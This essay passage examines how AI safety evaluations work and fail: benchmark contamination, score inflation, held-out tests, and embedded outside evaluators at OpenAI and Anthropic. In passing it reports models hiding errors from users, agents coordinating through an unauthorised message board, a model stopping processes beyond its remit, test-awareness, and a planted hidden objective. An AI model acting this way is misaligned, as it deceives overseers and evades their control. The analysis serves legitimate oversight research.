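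A developer that overestimated the test would then be worse off than one with no test. Without a test, the company in that example would hold its models back and gain nothing. If it trusted the weak test and released the 945 models that passed, it would gain 8,550 from the sound ones and lose 9,000 on the faulty ones, a net loss of 450.

Manheim argues that even bad evaluations give some information, and that policymakers who ignore them will fall back on intuition. He is right that imperfect evidence is usually better than none, and he adds that it works best when the people receiving it understand what the evaluators tested. The calculation suggests that this understanding is essential. A weak test does no harm to people who know it is weak, but it can persuade others to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

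The statistical objection is the easiest to answer. A test with 3,000 independent clean results would lower the bound to about 0.1%, which may be enough for a bank worried about rude replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to produce harmful output than sending ever more requests. Poor construct validity can often be fixed too. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5, no better than guessing, on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records.

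Careful testing can support some conclusions about what AI systems do not do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. But he also thought there was now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not cheat in pursuit of very long-term goals. That conclusion covers only current models, and each new generation would need fresh evidence.

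Problems of coverage and transfer are harder to fix before release, so most defenders of testing want to combine it with monitoring afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues base this approach on medicine. Trials before approval cannot reveal every side effect, so doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems to a shared database. Such reports helped researchers discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Developers can likewise use failures that occur after release to write better tests.

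Monitoring can also produce far tighter bounds on the rate of harmful answers. Suppose a product has received a million independent harmful requests and its monitor, which catches half of all harmful answers, has flagged none. The 95% upper bound on the rate is then about 3 / (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 6 in a million, compared with 1 in 100 from the original test. Because the requests came from real users, the developer doesn't have to show that they are realistic. The bound does depend on the share of harmful answers the monitor catches, which the developer needs another test to measure.

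OpenAI's long-running model gives some evidence that this works. The company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and its new monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low severity, and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. But an outsider might have graded one of the misses differently. It was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine, and it had no effect only because it timed out.

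Monitoring is a strong answer when the first failures are tolerable. A bank can apologise for a rude reply and correct the system. If the first failure is a working recipe for a nerve agent, the monitor may detect it only after somebody has the recipe, so the arguments about coverage, elicitation and transfer still mostly apply. In such cases a passed test is at most one part of a safety case, and the developer also needs protections that would work even if the test result were wrong, such as an independent filter or strict limits on who can use the model.

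## Can the same test both improve a system and vouch for it?

A test is most useful to a developer who runs it often and reads every failure. But the more the developer does this, the less a customer such as the bank can learn from the score about how the model will handle requests that nobody has corrected it on. People who value evaluation for improvement think it would be perverse to hide a model's failures from the engineers who could fix them, while those who value it for assurance reply that once the engineers have seen the failures, a better score may show only that the model has learned the test.

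Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 15 of 300 harmful requests. The engineers add those 15 requests to the training data, each paired with a refusal, and rerun the test. The model now refuses all 300. If it has learned a general lesson, it will also fail less often in real use. If it has learned only those 15 refusals, it will still fail on about 5% of real harmful requests, because users will hardly ever type the same 15. The score is the same either way, so the bank cannot tell which model it is buying.

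### How a score can rise while the fault remains

The engineers in this example did nothing dishonest. They fixed the instances they had found but may have left the cause unfixed, which is easy to do when a release is close.

Contamination can happen by accident. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include published tests and their answers, so a model can pass a test by reproducing memorized answers.

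A score can also mislead when no test questions have leaked. Engineers try many changes to a model's training and keep the ones that raise the score, a practice that *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) calls "hill-climbing". If the test contains only short messages in English, the engineers will keep changes that help with those, even if they make the model worse at long conversations in Welsh. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

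Finally, a developer can test many versions and pick the best score, which rewards luck. A version that fails on 1 in 100 harmful requests has a 4.9% chance of getting through a test of 300 without a failure. If a developer tests ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 40%. With 27 versions, it is about 74%. A customer who sees only the best result can't tell how many versions the developer tested.

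### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

The best evidence that these things happen comes from tests of capability, particularly coding. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before a person fixed it, and its repair must pass automatic checks that it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set and removed the unsuitable ones. The benchmark became a standard measure of progress across the industry.

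By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a check that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, so a correct repair could fail.

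Those faults lower scores, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raises them. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the check required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's working text showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three reproduced the original human repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's reference number.

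OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had added to any model's score. But 31 problems are 6.2% of the test, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, so even a little memorization could look like progress. The company stopped reporting results on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

It later withdrew that recommendation too. Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of those tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them (27.4% of the test) to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%).

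OpenAI's first audit had found that contamination was rarer in SWE-bench Pro and that no model had recited a complete repair. The newer test's main problem was broken tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound ones, but a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. A model with that score must have passed at least about 105 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some of those passes may be deserved, but some of the broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Replacing a worn-out test therefore helps only if somebody also audits the new one.

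### Private attempts at a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is harder to contaminate because it has no fixed questions. Members of the public type in whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one the public could use.

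Meta's 27 versions surely differed in quality, unlike the 27 equally faulty ones in the earlier calculation, so choosing the one with the highest score would have brought some real improvement. Luck would also have raised that score, and readers of the ranking could not tell how much each contributed.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on data from the site. When they raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is strong evidence that a developer can tune a model towards a test without seeing its exact questions. The evidence that the gain was not a real improvement is weaker, because the prompts come from real people and a model that answers them better may be more useful to them.

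Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. They disclose this, and their main proposal would apply to Cohere too. Under it, the site would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

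### How far this carries over to safety tests

The problem may well be worse for tests of refusal, because training on the questions, which is cheating on a coding test, is much of the work of making a model safe. The requests on which a model fails are the best material for teaching it to refuse, and a responsible developer would want to use them.

In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents' repairs generalised when the agents worked against several benchmarks but not when they worked against one. This is some direct evidence that hill-climbing can produce a narrow gain in safety even when the test questions stay hidden, and that developers can reduce the problem by using more varied tests.

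Tests of dangerous abilities are different because a low score is reassuring. A model that has memorised the answers to a test about biological weapons looks more dangerous than it is, so the developer is more cautious than necessary. Faulty grading is a bigger worry, because a check that rejects correct answers, as many in SWE-bench Verified did, makes the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous coding under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so the 82 faulty problems mattered for safety as well as for marketing.

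A question that no model has seen may still look like a test question. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card (Google's term for a system card) for a model released in August, reports that the model can tell when it is in a testing environment. A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested could pass a secret test as easily as a public one. The card does not report that Gemini 3.7 Flash does this.

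The coding audits are good evidence that developers' scores can drift from what they are supposed to measure, even when nobody intends it. The bank cannot use them to work out how much of a particular safety score is inflated, because that depends on how the developer used the test.

### Google DeepMind's separate tests

One solution is to have two tests. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this for its early Gemini models. The people building the model could run "development evaluations" as often as they liked, to track its progress and guide improvements. Before deciding whether to release a model, the company also ran "assurance evaluations" on the most important safety topics, using prompts that the development team could not see. The researchers said they had designed the assurance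 evaluations to deal with contamination and Goodhart's law.

Google still worked this way in 2025. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* describes assurance evaluations as internal tests at "arms-length" from the model's developers, who received high-level findings but not the individual prompts. The results went to the council that reviews releases, and to the teams putting the model into products, who used them to decide on further protections such as filters. So even the test reserved for assurance led to some improvement, though mostly in the safeguards around the model.

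Later documents describe the arrangement differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists development evaluations, automated red-teaming, ethics reviews, and red-teaming by specialists outside the model development team. It does not use the term "assurance evaluations" or mention held-out prompts, although it says the list is incomplete. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card (July 2026) places these specialists in the company's Trust & Safety organisation. As before, the model team gets only high-level findings. The teams are clearly still separate, but it is less clear whether there is still a secret set of prompts. Secret prompts may matter less with human red-teamers, who can invent new attacks in response to the model's answers.

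For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the published safety figures come from automated evaluations that the developers use as they work. They show the model doing 1.17 percentage points worse than its predecessor on the safety of its text answers and 0.48 points better on safety across languages. Google's staff checked the flagged answers and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The separate red team's results appear only in words: the model met the required thresholds for child safety, and its performance on other content was "similar or improved". The bank would probably have more confidence in the red team's result, yet it gets figures only for the development tests.

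The results of an assurance test may also stay inside the company for a while. Fortune (2025) asked Google about the missing safety documentation for a new Gemini model. A spokesperson replied that the company had completed both development and assurance evaluations before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Until the report appeared, Google's managers could use the results, but the public had only the company's word that the tests had taken place.

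### What it costs to hide a test

OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench because the problems, the checks and the human repairs were open to inspection. If a hidden safety test had as many bad questions, only its owner could notice, and the owner might not look. Outsiders would also have to trust that the questions were relevant and hard enough.

Developers also learn less from a hidden test. The sycophancy team described earlier found the cause of the problem by asking the model the same questions again without the user's opinion. A team that is told only "the model did badly on self-harm" has to guess which requests went wrong and why, and may fix the wrong thing.

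Hidden questions don't stay useful forever either. A developer that submits a version, fails, makes a small change and submits again is picking the best of many attempts, even though nobody has seen the questions. After ten attempts by versions no better than the first, the chance of at least one perfect score by luck is again about 40%. A held-out test therefore needs a limit on attempts, or new questions for each one.

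| How the score rises | Do hidden questions prevent it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the questions in training | Yes, as long as they stay hidden | Searching the training data for them |
| Engineers tuned the model towards the test | Only partly, if the hidden questions are in the same style | A test by different writers in a different format |
| The developer picked the best of many versions | No | Publishing every attempt, and retesting the chosen version on new questions |
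| Engineers fixed the instances and left the cause | Mostly, because the fixes do not cover questions they never saw | Testing many variations of the same fault |

Changing the questions regularly partly solves this, but it makes results harder to compare. The Gemini 2.5 report says that constant updates to its test prompts make strict comparisons between model generations difficult. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash says its figures are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. School examiners have a similar problem and can repeat a few old questions each year to help compare results, but any repeated question may have leaked.

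Outside evaluators face a further difficulty, because testing a developer's model usually means giving the developer their questions. In August 2026 Google announced a way round this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the test runs inside a sealed computing environment, where the evaluator cannot see the model's inner workings and Google cannot see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model tested as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI, which works on AI auditing, used some from the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

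OpenMined makes the software, so it benefits if the pilot succeeds, and a trial on one small model does not show that the method is practical for the largest. The method would still protect a test from contamination much better than a promise not to keep records. The trade-off is that Google could not see the model's responses either, so its engineers would have no transcripts to learn from unless the evaluators shared them.

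The same questions can serve both purposes if the evaluator first uses them once, in secret, to judge the finished model, and shares them with the engineers, along with the full transcripts, only after the release decision. The next release needs a new secret set. This arrangement gives the bank an untouched test and the engineers detailed feedback, though the feedback comes too late for the release in question unless the developer is willing to delay it and pay for another round of testing. The main burden is writing good new questions every time. OpenAI, which wants more privately written tests after its experience with SWE-bench, describes that approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

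### Measuring the gap

A developer could measure how much this matters fairly cheaply. Suppose it commissions 2,000 harmful requests from the same writers and splits them randomly into two halves. The engineers use one half as usual, reading the failures and training on them, while a separate evaluator keeps the other 1,000 secret. At the start, the model should give harmful answers at about the same rate in both halves, say 5%. After a few months of work, the evaluator tests the model on both halves again.

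If the model now fails on 0.5% of the open half and 3% of the held-out half, the engineers have removed about 40% of the problem, not the 90% implied by the open score. With 1,000 requests in each half, a gap of 2.5 percentage points is far too large to be chance (the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.6 points). If the two halves had improved equally, the case for using one test for both purposes would be much stronger, at least for that fault and that way of working.

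The locked half would share the open half's style, so the comparison would be better at detecting memorised questions than tuning towards that style. To detect such tuning, the evaluator also needs to test the model on requests from different writers, before and after the work. Results would vary with the fault, the training method and the number of rounds, so one company's gap could not be used to estimate the gap at other companies.

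Google DeepMind already separates the people who build its models from the people who run some of its safety tests, so it has much of what it needs for such a comparison. It could publish the gap and the number of versions it had tried without revealing any test questions.

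## Who should evaluate, with what access and at whose expense?

Google DeepMind's separate testers still work for Google. The bank may believe that they kept their prompts away from the engineers, but it has to rely on Google's account of what they found. For an independent account, it needs someone outside the company to run or check the tests, and that person needs the company's permission to see almost anything that isn't public.

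Developers have good reasons to do most evaluations themselves. Their staff know how they trained the model, which experiments failed and where the logs are, and they can start investigating the day something goes wrong. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's own finding that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider who received only the finished model would probably never have seen those instructions.

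Outsiders are more credible than staff, and they sometimes notice what staff have missed. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new weaknesses. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, so their success is also evidence that access matters.

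Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, thinks outsiders can confirm little without such access. Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may also arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. OpenAI had supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, but outsiders cannot learn about a company's procedures from an early version either.

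People disagree about how much outside evaluators should see, who should choose them and who should pay. Few now argue that only insiders or only outsiders should evaluate AI systems.

### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

Evaluators often ask for "more access", but different claims need different kinds.

| What the evaluator can use | A claim it helps to check | What could still mislead the evaluator |
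|---|---|---|
| The public interface | The product refuses a certain kind of request | A filter hides what the model itself can do |
| Unreleased models, with and without filters | The model could not do serious harm even if the filters failed | The model recognises the test and behaves differently |
| Reasoning traces, the model's working text | The model got a good result honestly, without cheating | The working text leaves out what actually led to the answer |
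| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Further training does not bring out a hidden ability | Methods for reading a model's inner workings are immature |
| Training data and records | Nobody trained the model on the test questions or rewarded it for deception | There is far too much data to read, so someone has to choose a sample |
| Staff | The company follows its written procedures | The company chooses who may speak, or staff fear the consequences |

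An evaluator with a complete copy of the weights can run the model, retrain it and examine its calculations, but can't tell whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm. An hour with the night-shift engineer may be more useful for that. To answer the bank's question about whether the developer tested the version it will receive, an evaluator needs configuration records, which reveal very little about how the model works. So a developer can refuse one kind of access for good reasons and still let an evaluator check many of its claims.

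Every kind of access also has drawbacks for the developer. CNA reports that companies worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. Such precautions are reasonable, but they also let the company see whom an evaluator meets, which may discourage employees from raising concerns in private.

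### Four teams and a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the value of access in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a study led by Anthropic researchers. They planted an objective in a language model and asked four teams that did not know the objective to identify it.

The objective concerned reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that graders supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the graders rather than a few separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

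Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. They searched the data, examined the model's inner workings and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The result fits the argument for access, but it comes from only four teams. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience or bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The training data was also unusually informative, because the researchers had planted the objective by writing documents about it. When a fault arises by accident, the training data may contain no such documents. Because the successful teams had both weights and data, their success doesn't show how well a team would do with only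 one of them.

Even so, the organisers of the game knew the right answer, which is an advantage almost no real evaluation has. When METR or Apollo reports finding nothing seriously wrong at a company, nobody can check whether it missed a serious problem.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after the Hugging Face attack, in which its agents had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, independently examining how the agents had behaved. The version of the report on Redwood Research's website gives the period they covered as 26 June to 13 July.

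Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that OpenAI originally allowed the investigators two days, then invited them back twice. That is to OpenAI's credit, because a company that wanted a superficial review could have stopped after the second day. But the investigators were there by invitation, and if OpenAI had not asked them back, they would have had to base their report on a third of the time.

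They also had more material than they had time to read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More seriously, agents that share the fault under investigation may overlook it or leave it out. With six days, the human investigators could check only a little of the agents' work.

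METR lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which it accepts no payment. The investigators stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Payment and censorship were therefore probably not the main weaknesses. The three investigators did not have enough time to read the evidence themselves, and more independence would not have solved that problem.

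### What Anthropic has put in place

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to non-public material. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to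 share such details when the risk justifies it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR keeps the six separate, so even its researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, but one of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

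Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It can investigate only narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding those rights after the review. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level for evaluators, who would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge. "Embedded evaluators" can therefore differ in what they may investigate and publish.

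Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because the banks know their own risks better than any outsider. The company admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is probably that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture is harder to defend. Under Anthropic's own conditions, evaluators must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on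 Anthropic's fees, but a damaging report could cost it business with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The terms below come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz and by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, from the assessors' posts and from press reports.

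| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test four claims about whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Find misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any its tests and monitors missed | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing the model's inner workings |
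| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning; selected tests; safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
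| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy on risk assessments | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with no results for internal-only models | Findings as the work goes on |
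| Staff interviews | People OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |

OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.

Goodfire's work has a different purpose from the rest. OpenAI says it is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this looks more like supplementation than confirmation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, although he welcomes the help. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the bank shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check.

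Apollo's assessment has the clearest structure. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had argued in October that a developer must be able to make four claims before it can safely continue. They concern subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
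- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

OpenAI adopted nearly the same four claims. This partly answers the objection that developers choose claims that are true but don't matter much, because the assessor proposed these claims first.

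Some of the claims take more access to check than others. To check whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo has to see the tasks, the model's attempts and the scores they received. UA.News reports that OpenAI will supply such records, with reasoning traces where available. The claim about internal use is harder to check. A single attempt at subversion would disprove it, but OpenAI's list for the first stage mentions monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. If Apollo can see only flagged behaviour, it can't find an attempt that the monitors missed. It would have to rely on the claim about detection to support the claim about use, so a fault in the monitors would weaken both.

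Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the relevant logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers about the monitor. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but it also keeps some true and important ones from the public.

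Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it cannot publish results for such models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. The committee may learn a good deal about the models that Apollo considers most worrying, while the bank and its insurer learn only about those already on sale.

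### "Employee-like" access and the dismissed researchers

The assessors don't claim to have what Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo calls the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, METR wanted outsiders to have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones judged the programme harshly, and disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

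Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the most specific criticisms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on OpenAI's approved list. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Assessors who can speak only to people on a list will mostly hear about problems that someone already expected to discuss.

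OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can get statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

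Both descriptions can be accurate. The assessors will see things that hardly any outsider has seen before, but still much less than an employee would. The reply explains why a first phase might be limited, but not why Altman promised more in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord on AI and did not mention Altman's promise. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the promise, but he hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access.

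OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, sharpened the dispute, and in October the dismissal became an argument about the evaluators. The three said they were worried that OpenAI was backing away from embedded evaluation. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not hired for one specific job. OpenAI says the four agreements begin a programme it intends to expand.

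The November terms support the researchers' complaint about access, since Transluce and Apollo describe similar limits. The terms don't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three, who may have been right about the policy and still lost their jobs for another reason. Whatever the reason, outside investigators depend on insiders who know where to look, and OpenAI had lost one who had already done that work.

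### The auditor's fee

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays for evaluations comes from audits of factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission yearly pollution audits from private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. In a two-year trial reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 473 plants there either to carry on as before or to have their audits under new rules.

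Under the old rules the audits were almost worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but when the researchers sent other teams to measure again, they found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was a real offender, about 56% of the plants with a clean report (52 of every 93) were over the limit, only slightly less than the 59% for all plants.

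The new rules changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams repeated some of the measurements, so auditors knew that someone might check their work. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The second result is especially important for AI safety because it connects honest reports to less actual harm.

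The trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on a client for work can become useless, even when the measurements are simple. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fee, because random assignment, repeat measurements and bonuses were introduced at the same time. AI also lacks some of the conditions that made the reform possible. A second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two good evaluators may disagree about what a model's transcript means. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but very few organisations could do METR's job. The reform also relied on a regulator that received the reports and could punish the plants.

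METR and Transluce have dealt with part of the problem by refusing payment, but OpenAI still chose them and can decide not to invite them back. METR earlier admitted that it left some unflattering claims out of its report on four companies, which suggests that wanting future access can influence an evaluator that takes no money. The Gujarat reform stopped plants from choosing or paying their auditors.

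*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit that would select and pay the assessors. On the spending figures Koivula and Tlaie used, $19–100 billion for each of the top companies, that is roughly $10–50 million a year per company. This would comfortably cover one of Brundage and colleagues' high-assurance audits, which they priced at several million dollars a year. Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

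A fund would also help evaluators who refuse developers' money and have to find it elsewhere. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits cover their own costs, and philanthropy may not be able to pay for many teams of six. But the fund's assessors would still need a contract or a law that gave them access to developers, and if developers dominated its board, they would regain much of the choice they had given up. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, provide the initial money, so the independence of the non-profit running the fund would matter a great deal.

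In the meantime, evaluators can at least disclose their terms in a common form. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and what it tells readers about both. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, and will also list what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the other assessors did the same, readers could compare the four arrangements without piecing them together from separate announcements. Disclosure would also make it harder for a company to present a weak arrangement as employee-like, though it wouldn't make the arrangement stronger.

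### What the pilots' reports would have to show

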